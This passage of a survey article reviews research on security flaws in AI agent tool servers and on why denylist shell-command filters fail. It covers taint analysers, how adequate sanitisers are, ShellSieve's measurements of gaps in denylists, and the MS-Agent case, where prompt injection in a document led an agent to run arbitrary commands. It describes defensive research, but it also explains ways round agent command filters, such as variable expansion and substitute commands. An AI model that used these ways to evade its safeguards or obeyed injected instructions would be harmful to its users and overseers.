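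All 118 paths end in a dangerous operation, so the scan provides little evidence of how well MCP-BiFlow detects flows that only return content to the model. The wider set of sources did help explain one finding, in which the dangerous text came from a website rather than from the tool's arguments: a server downloaded a report from the site and passed part of it to `eval`.

Hou and colleagues measured the value of entry-point recovery by switching it off and recounting the confirmed flaws. They used a finer unit for this comparison, so one server could contribute several instances of a flaw. The number of confirmed instances fell from 424 to 287, so about a third depended on recovering the entry points.

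### Tying an alert to its tool

CodeQL can do much better once it has suitable sources. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and adds about 1,200 lines of queries for tool servers. Its static phase checks for command injection, access to files outside the intended folder, and server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker chooses where a server sends network requests.

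In the first pass, the queries treat the parameters of tool functions as sources and search for paths to a list of sinks. For command injection, the list has 14 functions in JavaScript and TypeScript and 57 in Python. The search stops at recognised sanitisers.

An alert from this pass gives a file and a line but not the tool that a model would have to call. A second pass supplies the tool through what Sun and colleagues call anchor queries:

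1. One set of queries lists every function in the program with its first and last lines. VIPER-MCP selects the smallest function that contains the alert's source. In the line-counting server, a source on line 8 leads to `count_lines`.
2. Another set repeats the taint search and records which functions contain the source and the sink. VIPER-MCP matches these records to the original alerts, allowing a difference of one line.

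For each tool that could lead to a flaw, VIPER-MCP produces a short chain such as "`count_lines` → command injection at line 8". The static phase averaged 83 seconds per server in a sample of 500. A dynamic phase then confirms the alerts by running the server.

Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, one of them in a file-writing tool of bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop. They also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 in which two experts had found no exploitable flaw of this type:

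| Scanner | False alarms | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| VIPER-MCP | 0% | 7.7% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 43.1% | 63.8% |

Of the other two scanners, Cisco's assesses servers from their tool descriptions and other metadata, and MCPSafetyScanner probes them while they run. Neither traces data through code, so the comparison shows the benefit of reading the code but not how VIPER-MCP would do against another taint analyser. The error rates are also for the whole system. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only after confirming it on a running server, so the static alerts alone could have a higher rate of false alarms.

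The test set also favours VIPER-MCP, because it originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't yet cover, such as SQL injection.

Without the anchor queries, the miss rate on the full set rose from 7.7% to 34.6%. The taint search was the same in both cases, but without a tool's name the later test often tried the wrong tool.

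### Connections made by an agent framework

The agents that call these servers have similar gaps. In this example, `Agent` and `run` stand for functions of a framework, and a handoff allows one agent to transfer the task to another:

```python
counter = Agent(instructions="Count the lines of a file.",
                tools=[count_lines])
reader = Agent(instructions="Deal with the newest support ticket.",
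               tools=[read_newest_ticket], handoffs=[counter])
run(reader, request, session=shared_session)
```

A stranger's support ticket can influence `reader`, which can hand the task to `counter`, which can call `count_lines`. None of these steps is an ordinary function call in the developer's code. A list of sinks would include the shell command inside `count_lines`, but it wouldn't show that the ticket can influence that command.

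AgentFlow, which Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AGENTFLOW*, adds these connections. It builds a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, stored memory and policies such as a requirement for human approval. Some edges show which components belong together, and others show where control or data can pass. For example, if one agent writes to a shared session and another reads from it, data can flow from the first to the second even if neither hands control to the other.

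AgentFlow reports a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c when three conditions hold:

```text
data can flow from p to a
control can pass from a to c
a can supply the arguments of c
```

The source code doesn't determine which tool a model will choose, so the graph includes every choice the framework permits. AgentFlow recognises 143 constructs from five Python frameworks. It doesn't trace data inside the tools, so an auditor would still need an ordinary taint analysis to see what `count_lines` does with its path.

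Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent projects, and it reported risks in 238 of them. In 41 of the 238, the agent's tool could run commands or code. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 reports and judged 73 correct. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a valid path from prompt to tool, but the researchers didn't consider the operation dangerous enough. Thirteen of these involved file access without writing or deleting, and five involved calculators too restricted to run general code. Better descriptions of what each sink does would remove more of these false alarms than better tracking of connections.

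### The same sink in different circumstances

Even a correct list of sinks does little to show which operations need attention. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates this with three tools that contain the same command. In the first, the agent's input reaches the command. The second overwrites the input with a constant before the command runs, and the third checks it against an allow-list. A search for the operation alone would match all three.

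Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, still begins with a fixed list of sinks, but it builds a small graph around each match. It works backward from the matched operation to find inputs that may influence it, and records any visible checks and the kind of effect the operation can have. An edge means only that the code contains evidence of a connection, so a recorded check may be incomplete.

AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories. It connected 41% of them to a possible source and found signs of a check for 13%. The other 59% aren't necessarily safe, because the analysis mostly covers the code around each operation and can miss a source that reaches it through other functions. It found a possible source for 84% of file writes, 11% of calls to external tools and only 2% of browser control operations. These differences may reflect what the analyser can follow more than they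 reflect risk.

Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or conditions of use. These cases were not a random sample, but they show that a working path to a dangerous operation can often be acceptable in context.

In a separate test on nine cases, the full graph kept 91% of the relevant context, compared with 20% for the operation alone. This result is less informative because showing the operation alone omits sources and checks by design.

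### Flaws in the agent's own code

Some flaws are in the code that runs the agent rather than in any one tool. This code builds prompts, dispatches tool calls, loads extensions and decides what needs permission. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used published flaws in OpenClaw to develop ClawAudit, a set of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for such code.

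Many of the rules flag a risky operation in a function that lacks the expected check. One family, for instance, flags code that builds a file path from outside input without confirming that the path stays in the permitted folder. A list of sinks can't express this, because the operation is a fault only when no check covers it.

The researchers based the rules on 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April 2026 and tested them on 217 later ones. Adding ClawAudit raised Semgrep's recall on the later advisories from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The test counted an advisory as detected if the analyser raised any alert in a file the developers changed to fix the flaw. An unrelated alert in the same file would also count, so the real recall may be lower.

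Such broad rules produce many alerts. On a current version of OpenClaw, each analyser raised more than 3,400. The researchers checked 50, and only six (a precision of 12%) matched the fault the rule was meant to find. Most rules use a variable's name to decide whether an outsider controls its value, but many variables with suspicious names hold trusted data. The six correct alerts all came from different, narrowly written rules.

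Incomplete denylists were especially hard to detect. With ClawAudit, Semgrep found 37.5% of the advisories about them and CodeQL found half. A list with a missing entry looks the same as a complete one, so a rule can't detect the omission unless someone specifies what the list should contain.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, including the one for command injection, failed to finish within four hours each on the OpenClaw code. Anyone who relies on a clean result should check that the relevant query finished.

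### Confirmed flaws and servers scanned

It is tempting to divide the number of flaws by the number of servers and treat the result as a prevalence rate, the proportion of all tool servers that are vulnerable. A third study shows how much such a figure depends on the method. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested running servers on the public internet in July 2026, without analysing their source code:

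| Study | Examined | Found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 server repositories | 118 paths in 87 servers | 0.56% of servers |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 server repositories | 106 flaws | 0.27 flaws per 100 servers |
| Padilla | 414 running servers | 68 flaws | 16 flaws per 100 servers |

The last ratio is about 60 times the second, but this doesn't mean that running servers are 60 times as vulnerable. Padilla looked for ten classes of flaw, compared with three for VIPER-MCP, and one server can have several flaws. Hou and colleagues use yet another unit, counting paths.

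The scans of repositories also count only flaws that the analyser detected and the researchers could confirm. Each analyser misses some flaws, including every kind it doesn't cover, so 87 servers is a minimum for the 15,452 repositories that Hou and colleagues scanned, provided that their confirmations are right. Sun and colleagues exclude tools that are meant to run commands, although such tools can be dangerous without any coding error. Padilla found 687 tools on public servers that exposed a shell without access controls.

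That minimum can't be generalised to other servers, because none of the three groups drew a random sample. Tang and colleagues found 124,267 distinct server projects with available source code in 17 marketplaces. Both repository scans left out languages their analysers couldn't read, and counted an abandoned experiment the same as a server with thousands of users. Padilla points out that a running server can also differ from its published code, since the operator may use another version or add protections. The population also changes quickly. Of the servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

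To estimate prevalence, researchers would need to take a random sample from a defined population and examine servers that raised no alert. Wang and colleagues did the second for agents, inspecting 100 that had powerful tools but no report from AgentFlow. AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine of them. It reported nothing in 5,161 of the 5,399 projects, so the missed risks could outnumber the reported ones if many of those projects contain agents with powerful tools.

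## When a check on the path makes it safe

A check between a source and a sink, of the kind AgentSecGraph records, doesn't necessarily make the path safe, because it may accept input that still does harm. An auditor needs a standard for judging the check before using it as a reason to close a report.

A sanitiser is adequate for a sink if, whatever string it lets through, the sink performs only operations that the policy permits. The result can depend on more than the string, so the full condition includes the state of the computer, such as its files and the shell's variables:

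```text
for every string x that the sanitiser lets through,
and every state s in which the sink may run:
    the policy permits operation(x, s)
```

If the sanitiser rewrites its input, as `shlex.quote` does, x is the rewritten string.

A developer has to specify the sink and the policy before applying this condition. Because the condition covers every string, successful tests don't establish that a sanitiser is adequate, but a single counterexample shows that it isn't. A sanitiser that refuses everything is adequate but useless, so a developer also has to consider how much legitimate work a check blocks.

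### Input that changes a command's structure

In a tool like the line counter, the developer writes most of the command and leaves a gap for the input. The fixed part shows what the developer meant the command to do. Su and Wassermann used this to formally define command injection in their 2006 paper, *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*. They studied web applications that insert user input into database queries, but their definition applies to any language with a grammar.

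The definition relies on the parse tree, which shows how the parts of a command fit together. A simplified tree for `wc -l notes.txt` has one node for the whole command and, below it, one for each of the three words. The developer wrote `wc -l` and the model wrote `notes.txt`.

The developer chooses a set U of grammatical units that input may form, such as a number, a name or a word. An input is a valid syntactic form if some node of a kind in U covers exactly that input, with nothing missing and nothing extra. A completed command is an injection attack if it meets two conditions:

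1. It has a valid parse tree, so the interpreter would not simply reject it.
2. At least one input in it is not a valid syntactic form.

Suppose U contains only words. The path `notes.txt` passes. `annual report.txt` fails because it forms two words and no node covers just those two. `Q&A notes.txt` fails because the `&` ends one command and starts another. Either file name could occur without an attacker, so the definition covers a model's mistakes as well as attacks.

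Su and Wassermann's tool, SQLCheck, applies the definition while a program runs. It puts a marker before and after each input, and these stay in place as the program builds the query. SQLCheck then parses the marked query with a modified grammar in which a pair of markers may surround only a unit in U. If parsing fails, SQLCheck blocks the query. Otherwise, it removes the markers and sends the query to the database. The markers resemble taint marks, but they record exactly which characters came from outside.

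Su and Wassermann prove that this procedure lets a query through if and only if the query is grammatical and is not an attack under their definition. They tested SQLCheck on five web applications, each in two programming languages. It blocked all 36,848 attempted attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate queries, and took about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from published exploits and were not written to defeat SQLCheck. Its markers were random four-letter strings, which an attacker could have found by trying every possibility. As a fix, the paper describes escaping any marker that appears in the input.

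A shell needs a stricter choice of U than a database does. According to The Open Group, when a shell first splits its input into words, it keeps a wildcard, variable or embedded command inside the word where it appears. The path `*.txt` is therefore one word in the tree and passes the test, but the shell later replaces it with the names of all matching files. To exclude such cases, U must contain only literal words, which the shell passes on unchanged. Su and Wassermann discuss shell commands only briefly and tested their method only on database queries.

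Their definition also assumes that the developer's fixed text states what the command should do. A tool that runs whole commands from a model has no fixed text. The root of the parse tree covers the entire input, so every command is an attack under this definition unless U includes whole commands, in which case none is. The definition therefore can't separate acceptable commands from harmful ones for these tools, and the developer has to write a policy.

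Even in the line counter, preserving the structure may not be enough, because the path of a private file can be a single literal word. If the policy limits the tool to a project folder, the sanitiser also has to check that the path leads to a file inside that folder.

### Adequate in one position only

In one of Su and Wassermann's examples, an online shop's web page doubles each single-quote character in two inputs before adding them to a database query. This protects the customer's name, which the query puts between quotes, but not the card type, which is a number without quotes. An attacker can extend the query there without typing a quote.

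`shlex.quote` is adequate only for passing a string as one argument to a program through a POSIX shell. It puts single quotes around any string that needs them, and the shell treats every character between single quotes literally. A single quote in the input would end the quoted text, so `shlex.quote` handles that character separately. The shell then removes the quotes and passes the original string to the program as one argument. This works for every string.

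A different position or policy can make the same function inadequate:

| Where the quoted path goes | Policy | Is `shlex.quote` adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate argument | The program receives exactly this text as one argument | Yes |
| Between double quotes that the developer has already written | The same | No, because the shell still expands variables there |
| A command that a second shell will interpret | The same | No, because the first shell removes the quotes |
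| The first word of the command | Only `wc` may run | No, because the word can name any program |
| A separate argument | The tool may read only the project folder | No, because quoting doesn't change which file the path names |

Putting double quotes around an already quoted filename is an easy mistake to make, because it looks like extra protection. If a file is named `$5 lunch.txt`, the command becomes `wc -l "'$5 lunch.txt'"`. Single quotes are ordinary characters inside double quotes, so the shell replaces `$5` with its fifth parameter, which is normally empty, and `wc` looks for a file called `' lunch.txt'`.

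Some tools leave the command as it is and search the whole line for forbidden patterns. To show that such a check is adequate, a developer would have to prove that no line without a match can do anything forbidden, and almost every possible line has no match.

A pattern that describes permitted input is much easier to justify than a denylist. Suppose a check accepts a path only if it consists entirely of lower-case letters followed by `.txt`. None of these characters is special to the shell, so every accepted path remains one literal word. The developer can establish this from the pattern alone, without anticipating attacks.

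### Barriers, discounts and a model's judgement

Static analysers rarely prove that a check is adequate. CodeQL and Semgrep stop tracking taint at any listed sanitiser, or barrier. This removes a false alarm if the check is adequate, but otherwise it hides every path through the check without warning the auditor. A rule that matches only the name `shlex.quote`, for instance, would also accept the command with double quotes. *Static Analysis and Web App Security* (2010), a University of Washington lecture that covers Su and Wassermann's paper, points out that checked input is not always safe.

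Barriers also cause false positives. Even if a developer's own checking function is adequate, the analyser will keep reporting the path until someone adds the function to its rules.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an analyser that lowers its confidence in a finding when it detects a check. Findings start with a confidence of 0.90 in a tool function and 0.55 in an ordinary function. A check multiplies this by 0.20, which gives 0.18 or 0.11. Agent Audit suppresses findings below 0.30, so it reports neither. Even a finding with a confidence of 1 would fall to 0.20. Unless another adjustment raises the score, the reduction has the same effect as a barrier.

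The discount is the same however good the check is, so `shlex.quote` gets the same factor as `isinstance`, a Python function that tests a value's type. Confirming that a value is a whole number can make it safe to put in a command, but confirming that a path is a string doesn't make it safe, because `Q&A notes.txt` is a string too. Agent Audit also tracks data only within a single function, so it can't follow a path into a developer's own checking function to determine what that function accepts.

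Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in its developers' benchmark, including all 19 that involved injection or remote code execution, and raised six false alarms. The results don't separate flaws behind an inadequate check from flaws with no check, so they don't show how often the discount hides a real flaw.

TaintP2X asks a language model whether a check makes the data safe. The model can consider checks that no rule lists and take into account where the input goes in the command. In tests on public repositories, this review removed many false alarms but also some correct reports. A model may accept a check because the check looks reasonable or has a reassuring name, and its answer may change between runs. An auditor can make the review more useful by asking the model to support each rejection with a harmful string that the check accepts, and each approval with an argument that covers every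 string the check accepts.

For paths to a shell, a team can limit barriers to the few functions it has shown to be adequate, and tie each one to a position and a policy. If a path has any other check, the analyser can still report the path and show the check beside the report. A denylist that searches a shell command should never count as a barrier, because the shell expands variables and removes quotes after the search, so the command that runs can differ from the text that was searched.

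### What the filter reads and what the shell runs

The first argument against denylists has four premises:

1. The filter examines the text of a command before the shell receives it.
2. The shell decides what to run only after expanding that text.
3. The expansion depends on variables, files and earlier commands that the filter does not examine.
4. A denylist admits any text that matches none of its patterns.

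A denylist will therefore let through some commands that the policy forbids, unless its patterns happen to match every string that the shell could expand into one.

Suppose a policy forbids printing the word "blue", and a filter blocks any line that contains `blue`. The filter blocks `echo blue`, which would print the word, but allows `echo $COLOUR`, which doesn't contain it. The shell replaces `$COLOUR` with the variable's value, so the allowed line complies with the policy if the value is `green` but prints the forbidden word if it is `blue`.

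The text is identical in both cases, so a filter that reads only the text must treat them alike. An adequate filter has to refuse the line because admitting it would sometimes allow a forbidden operation, even though refusing it will sometimes block a permitted one. A denylist refuses only text that matches a pattern, so the developer would have to anticipate every form of text whose result can vary in this way.

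Variables are only one source of variation. The Open Group specifies the order in which a POSIX shell processes a command, and almost every step can depend on something outside the text:

| Step | What the result depends on, apart from the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace aliases, which are short names for other text | Aliases that earlier commands defined | `echo` may stand for a longer command |
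| Expand `~` (the home folder), variables, embedded commands and arithmetic | Variables and the output of other commands | `echo $COLOUR` prints the variable's value |
| Split the expanded text into separate arguments | A variable that lists the separators | A value with a space in it can become two arguments |
| Replace wildcards with matching file names | The files in the folder | `echo *.txt` prints `blue.txt` if that file exists |
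| Remove quotation marks | Nothing | `echo 'red'` prints `red` |
| Find what to run | Functions and the list of folders to search | `echo` may run a function that has the same name |

The shell expands the first word of a command as well as its arguments. The first item left after expansion becomes the command name, so the command text need not contain the name of the program that runs.

Earlier commands matter most when a shell stays open between tool calls, as it does in Anthropic's Bash tool. One call can read a file into a variable, and a later call can use that variable. A filter that checks each call separately doesn't have the file's contents and can't link the two calls.

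The result also depends on which shell is in use. According to GNU's *Shell Expansions*, the widely used shell bash expands braces before any other expansion, so `echo {red,green}` prints two words. POSIX allows this expansion but doesn't require it, and a shell without it prints the braces unchanged. A filter written for one shell can therefore wrongly allow or block a command that runs in another.

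A developer can weaken the third premise by starting a new shell for every call, with fixed variables and no aliases or functions. This removes much of the hidden state but not all of it, because an agent that edits a project needs access to the project's files, which change as it works.

The argument shows that a denylist cannot guarantee a policy, but not how often a forbidden command will get through. A model that issues a forbidden command by mistake usually writes it in its ordinary form, and a denylist may well catch it. An attacker who can influence the model will look for a form that the denylist allows. Separately, the list may omit a dangerous command altogether.

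### The MS-Agent case

MS-Agent, ModelScope's open-source framework for building agents, includes a tool that runs shell commands. The `check_safe` method compares each command with a denylist of regular expressions. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), attackers could get past this filter and run arbitrary commands with the permissions of the agent's process.

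An attacker could do this through prompt injection in a document or code that a user asked the agent to examine. If the model then produced a harmful command that matched none of the patterns, the tool passed it to the shell. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, calls filtering by denylist inherently fragile. It recommends strict allowlists and stronger isolation instead.

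An analyser that treated `check_safe` as a barrier would have reported nothing here. A language model reviewing the path might also have classified it as safe because of the method's name.

OSV's vulnerability record for the flaw, *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), was last modified on 12 August. It lists version 1.6.0rc1 and earlier as affected and gives no fixed version. OSV's record for the Python package, *PYSEC-2026-2668* (2026), gives the same last affected version. ModelScope released version 1.6.0 on 23 March, three weeks after the disclosure, but the changes listed in ModelScope's *MS-Agent* don't include a security fix. The CERT Coordination Center notified ModelScope in January and had received no statement when it published its note. The records don't establish whether version 1.6.0 is safe, so a team that uses it should test the filter or keep the shell tool isolated.

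The severity score in the record is 6.5 out of 10 ("medium"), which assumes a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. The score may be too low for a particular installation, because the harm an arbitrary command can do depends on what the agent's process can access. MS-Agent's *Tools* documentation describes a sandbox as the default for code execution and advises against running shell commands directly on the host in production. A sandbox would limit the damage from a command that passed the filter, but the filter would still be inadequate.

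### Parsing first and asking about the rest

A developer can accept the argument against denylists and still keep a filter, provided that the filter works differently. Instead of searching the raw text, it parses the command as the shell would, decides the cases it can predict and sends the others to a person:

```text
tree = parse(command)
if parsing fails:
    ask a person
for each command c in tree, including any inside other commands:
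    if the policy forbids c:
        refuse
    if any word of c depends on an expansion:
        ask a person
if nobody has refused:
    run the command
```

Under the policy against printing "blue", this filter runs `echo red` and blocks `echo blue`. It refers `echo $COLOUR` and `echo *.txt` to a person because their text alone doesn't show what they will print.

This is the best reply to the argument, because it removes most of the filter's dependence on hidden state. If a command consists only of literal words, variables and files can't change them. The filter no longer relies on guesswork for any other command.

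But the filter is also no longer a pure denylist. It works as an allow-list of forms, because it runs a command without asking only if the command has a predictable form. The policy in the pseudocode could still be a list of forbidden programs, which would let any unlisted program run. The Python package *safecmd*, as described on PyPI, closes this gap too. It uses an existing bash parser to build a syntax tree, then checks every command in the tree against an allow-list. By default, the list contains commands that only read data or whose effects are easy to reverse.

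The coding tool Cursor has moved in the same direction and now requires approval for anything its parser can't classify, according to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents. The change came five months after the security company Pillar reported a way around the earlier check. Docker argues that the wider problem remains, because a filter examines the command while something else may be changing the environment the command runs in.

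A filter and a shell can interpret a command differently even when it contains only literal words. The filter's parser may follow the rules of a different shell, or a shell function may run instead of the intended program. One remedy is to take the words from the syntax tree, find the intended program by its full path and start it with an argument vector. This works for simple commands, but pipelines and redirections require extra code.

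Datadog avoids the disagreement by using its own interpreter, rshell, which never starts a shell on the host. The same program checks and runs each command, so no second interpreter can parse the text differently. Each command in rshell has a separate implementation with its own safety limits. However, the agent can use only the commands that rshell's developers have implemented.

For most teams, the main drawback of parsing first is the number of approval prompts. The filter prompts the user whenever a command contains something unpredictable, such as a variable or a wildcard. If an agent runs 200 commands in an afternoon and 15% of them contain one, the user has to answer 30 prompts. Most of these will be about harmless commands, since developers use variables and wildcards all the time.

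Someone who has approved the first 25 commands may not read the next five carefully, or may turn the prompts off. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) surveyed eleven open-source agents and found ten exposed to injected shell commands. The eleventh parsed commands before running them and asked the user about any that contained expansions, but its automatic command-line mode ran those commands without asking.

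A filter can avoid some prompts by doing some of the shell's expansion itself. It can replace `*.txt` with the matching file names, check the resulting command and run exactly that version through an argument vector. It can also accept an expansion wherever every possible result is harmless. For example, if the policy didn't restrict what `echo` prints, the filter could allow any variable as an argument to `echo`. Each exception needs its own justification, which has to show that the check is still adequate for every value the variable could hold.

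A person whose prompt shows only `echo $COLOUR` can't predict the result any better than the filter can, so the prompt should show the command after expansion. The agent should then run that exact version, so that a later change to the variable has no effect.

In an automated build or an overnight task, nobody is available to approve commands. The agent can refuse every unpredictable command, which keeps the filter adequate but stops some legitimate work. If it approves them automatically, it restores the default that made the denylist unsafe. An analyser should therefore treat a parse-first filter as a barrier only in configurations where unpredictable commands wait for approval or fail, and should still report the path for any setting that turns approval off.

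## Why lists of forbidden commands are incomplete

A denylist could fail to enforce a policy even if the filter read every command exactly as the shell will run it. A policy usually forbids an effect, such as deleting the user's photographs, while a denylist forbids specific commands. Many commands can have the same effect, and whoever writes the list has to find all of them.

The problem is older than agents. The Unix program `sudo` lets users run commands with administrator rights, and an administrator can permit every command except a few. A CentOS patch to the `sudo` manual warns that this approach "rarely works as intended".

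### Blocked and incompletely blocked operations

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, put the argument into formal terms. A denylist L is a set of rules. Each rule looks at a command c and its arguments a, and L rejects the command if any rule matches. An operation o is a function that takes one state of the computer to another, for example from a state in which a file exists to one in which it doesn't. A command performs o on a host h, meaning a particular computer, if running it changes the state from s to o(s). Three definitions follow:

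```text
o is blocked:               L rejects at least one (c, a) on h that performs o
o is fully blocked:         o is blocked, and
                            L rejects every (c, a) on h that performs o
o is incompletely blocked:  o is blocked, and
                            L admits at least one (c, a) on h that performs o
```

The second definition corrects a slip in the printed formula, which has an extra "not" and so requires L to admit every command that performs o. That contradicts the first condition and would mean that no operation could be fully blocked. Chen and Lin's explanation of the formula agrees with the corrected version above.

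Suppose a host has only five commands, all invented, and a denylist with two rules, which reject `show diary.txt` and `bin diary.txt`.

| Command | Effect | Does the list reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| `show diary.txt` | Prints the diary | Yes |
| `recite diary.txt` | Prints the diary with numbered lines | No |
| `bin diary.txt` | Deletes the diary | Yes |
| `twin diary.txt page.txt` | Copies the diary to a new file | No |
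| `tally diary.txt` | Prints the number of lines | No |

Deleting the diary is fully blocked, because only `bin` can do it. Reading is only partly blocked, because `recite` also prints the text. Copying isn't blocked at all, so Chen and Lin leave it out of their measure, reasoning that the author may not object to it.

A third rule, against `recite diary.txt`, would fully block reading the file. If someone then installed a sixth command that prints files, the list would be incomplete again, so its completeness also depends on which commands the host has installed.

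The definitions also apply to one command at a time. An agent could copy the diary to `page.txt` with `twin` and then run `show page.txt`. Neither command matches a rule, but the agent gets the diary's text. A list can therefore meet the definition of full blocking and still fail to keep a file private.

Rules are even harder to write for commands that can run any program the agent writes. The rule would have to detect whether the program reads the diary, and no algorithm can do this for every program. The rule's author can be certain only by rejecting the command altogether.

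### How ShellSieve measured the gaps

Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve to measure how often real denylists fail to fully block an operation. They collected 1,709 lists from public GitHub repositories that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, three agents that run shell commands. The lists contain 13,332 rules, or about eight each. ShellSieve covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group.

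It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a command's documentation and proposes arguments with which that command, on its own, might perform one of the seven operations.
2. ShellSieve runs the command in a sandbox on newly made test files and checks the effect. To test for reading, it puts a random marker in a file and looks for the marker in the output.
3. If the test fails, the model sees the error and can revise its proposal up to five times.
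4. ShellSieve applies the same procedure to the commands on each denylist, which shows what the list blocks. It then looks for other commands that perform the same operations and that the list admits.

The tests are looser than the definition. `recite` adds line numbers, so it doesn't leave exactly the same state as `show`, but ShellSieve would classify both as reading because the marker appears in both outputs. This is sensible, since adding line numbers doesn't hide a secret.

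Among lists that blocked a given operation in some form, between 69.0% and 98.6% blocked it incompletely, depending on the operation. The rates were high for all three agents. Lists from the most popular projects sometimes did better, but only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), too few to establish a trend.

Chen and Lin ran each command to guard against fabricated ones in the language model's output. That output may still omit some commands, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. They tested one host, a standard Debian Linux container.

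A command that gets past a denylist may still be blocked. These agents typically check the denylist first, then a list of permitted commands, and refer everything else to a person or an automated reviewer. ShellSieve measures only whether a command gets past the denylist.

### What it would take to complete a list

Chen and Lin also counted how many commands an author would have to add to block each operation fully:

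| Operation | Fewest | Mean | Most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Blocking everything that a list partly blocks would take 180 additions on average, and 603 for the worst list.

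The 217 additions for reading may count several forms of one command separately. Chen and Lin include only 144 commands when they compare how many of the seven operations each command performs. If the larger figure does contain such repeats, a denylist author could write fewer rules by blocking whole programs, but those rules would also block the programs' harmless uses.

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, gives the history of a single list. Roy wanted to keep a coding agent from reading confidential parts of a physics program, and revised a denylist over five weeks while the two protected paths stayed the same:

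| Version | Rules | New command names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 14 | – |
| First revision | 488 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 0 |

The count of new names is a poor guide to whether the list is as close to complete as it appears. The last revision added 30 rules because the list had blocked 15 commands from opening the protected folder but had not blocked them from opening the single protected file. The list also had to permit the compiler, which must open the confidential files to build the program. A rule that names a command can't control what a permitted program does with the files it opens.

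### Why authors leave commands out

People who write denylists may not know some of the commands they need to forbid. Chen and Lin tested this with Debian's survey of software use, which ranks programs by popularity. Less popular commands were more likely to get past a denylist, except for deletion, where there was almost no relationship to popularity. Chen and Lin conclude that ignorance is one cause of incomplete lists.

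The test is weaker than it looks because it counts a command as a gap if even one list blocks the operation and omits that command. With so many short lists, almost any command that can perform an operation will be missing from at least one. The result may therefore mean that less popular commands are more likely to be capable of these operations, not that authors are more likely to overlook them. Popularity is also only a rough measure of what an author knows.

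Another explanation is that list authors deliberately leave multi-purpose commands available, because blocking them would stop ordinary work. Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that perform several of the seven operations with 109 that perform one. The median multi-purpose command got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for the median single-purpose command, which they take as support. But they added up the gaps across all seven operations, so a command that performs several has more chances to be counted. That could produce a difference even if no omission was deliberate. A better test would check, one operation at a time, whether list authors omit multi-purpose commands more often than single-purpose ones.

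Chen and Lin reject a third explanation, that people who write denylists miss commands whose abilities are hidden. To test this, they used short community-written help pages to identify what each command is best known for. If hidden abilities were the main problem, gaps should be more common among commands whose pages don't mention the operation. Instead, 40.1% of commands whose page mentions an operation were gaps for it, compared with 5.7% of the rest.

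This comparison includes commands that can't perform the operation. A command whose page mentions reading files can nearly always read files, so the first group was bound to have the higher rate. The percentages also don't show which group contains more gaps. For reading, the rates were 45.0% and 15.3%. If 100 pages mentioned reading and 1,000 didn't, there would be 45 gaps in the first group and 153 in the second. The data therefore don't rule out the explanation that most gaps are in commands whose pages don't mention the operation.

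### What the authors meant to block

All these results depend on ShellSieve's assumption that the operations a list blocks are the ones its author wanted to block. Chen and Lin argue that an author who wants to block an operation will list at least one command for it, and that authors avoid unnecessary rules because these get in the way of work.

The inference can fail when a command does several things. For example, a list might block `easel`, an invented text editor that waits for someone to type, only because the agent would get stuck. ShellSieve would record that the list blocks reading and writing, then count every other command for reading or writing as a gap.

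Rules against running code raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. ShellSieve has no category for running code, which isn't a single change to the file system, so it treats these rules as attempts to block several file operations. A rule meant only to stop the agent from running unreviewed scripts would therefore look like a failed attempt to block those operations.

In slides from UT Austin, a lecturer describes about 20 deny rules as "accident guardrails" against "the classic disasters", and relies on saved copies and code review for everything else. ShellSieve could correctly classify this list as incomplete, but the list may still serve the lecturer's purpose.

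Many projects include a file of plain-language instructions on what an agent must not do. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 such files written for Claude Code and found that only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. A rule against running one named command has an exact counterpart in a denylist, but a rule against saving secrets in the project's history doesn't, because the controls can match commands and paths but can't recognise a secret in a file.

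Yan did not compare these instructions with the projects' own denylists, but another researcher could. A denylist that blocks only one command for reading a file is incomplete by the project's own standard if the instructions forbid reading the file, but complete if they forbid only that command. Until someone makes this comparison, the ShellSieve percentages show how many lists have gaps, but not how many authors wanted those gaps closed.

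### Denylists as protection against accidents

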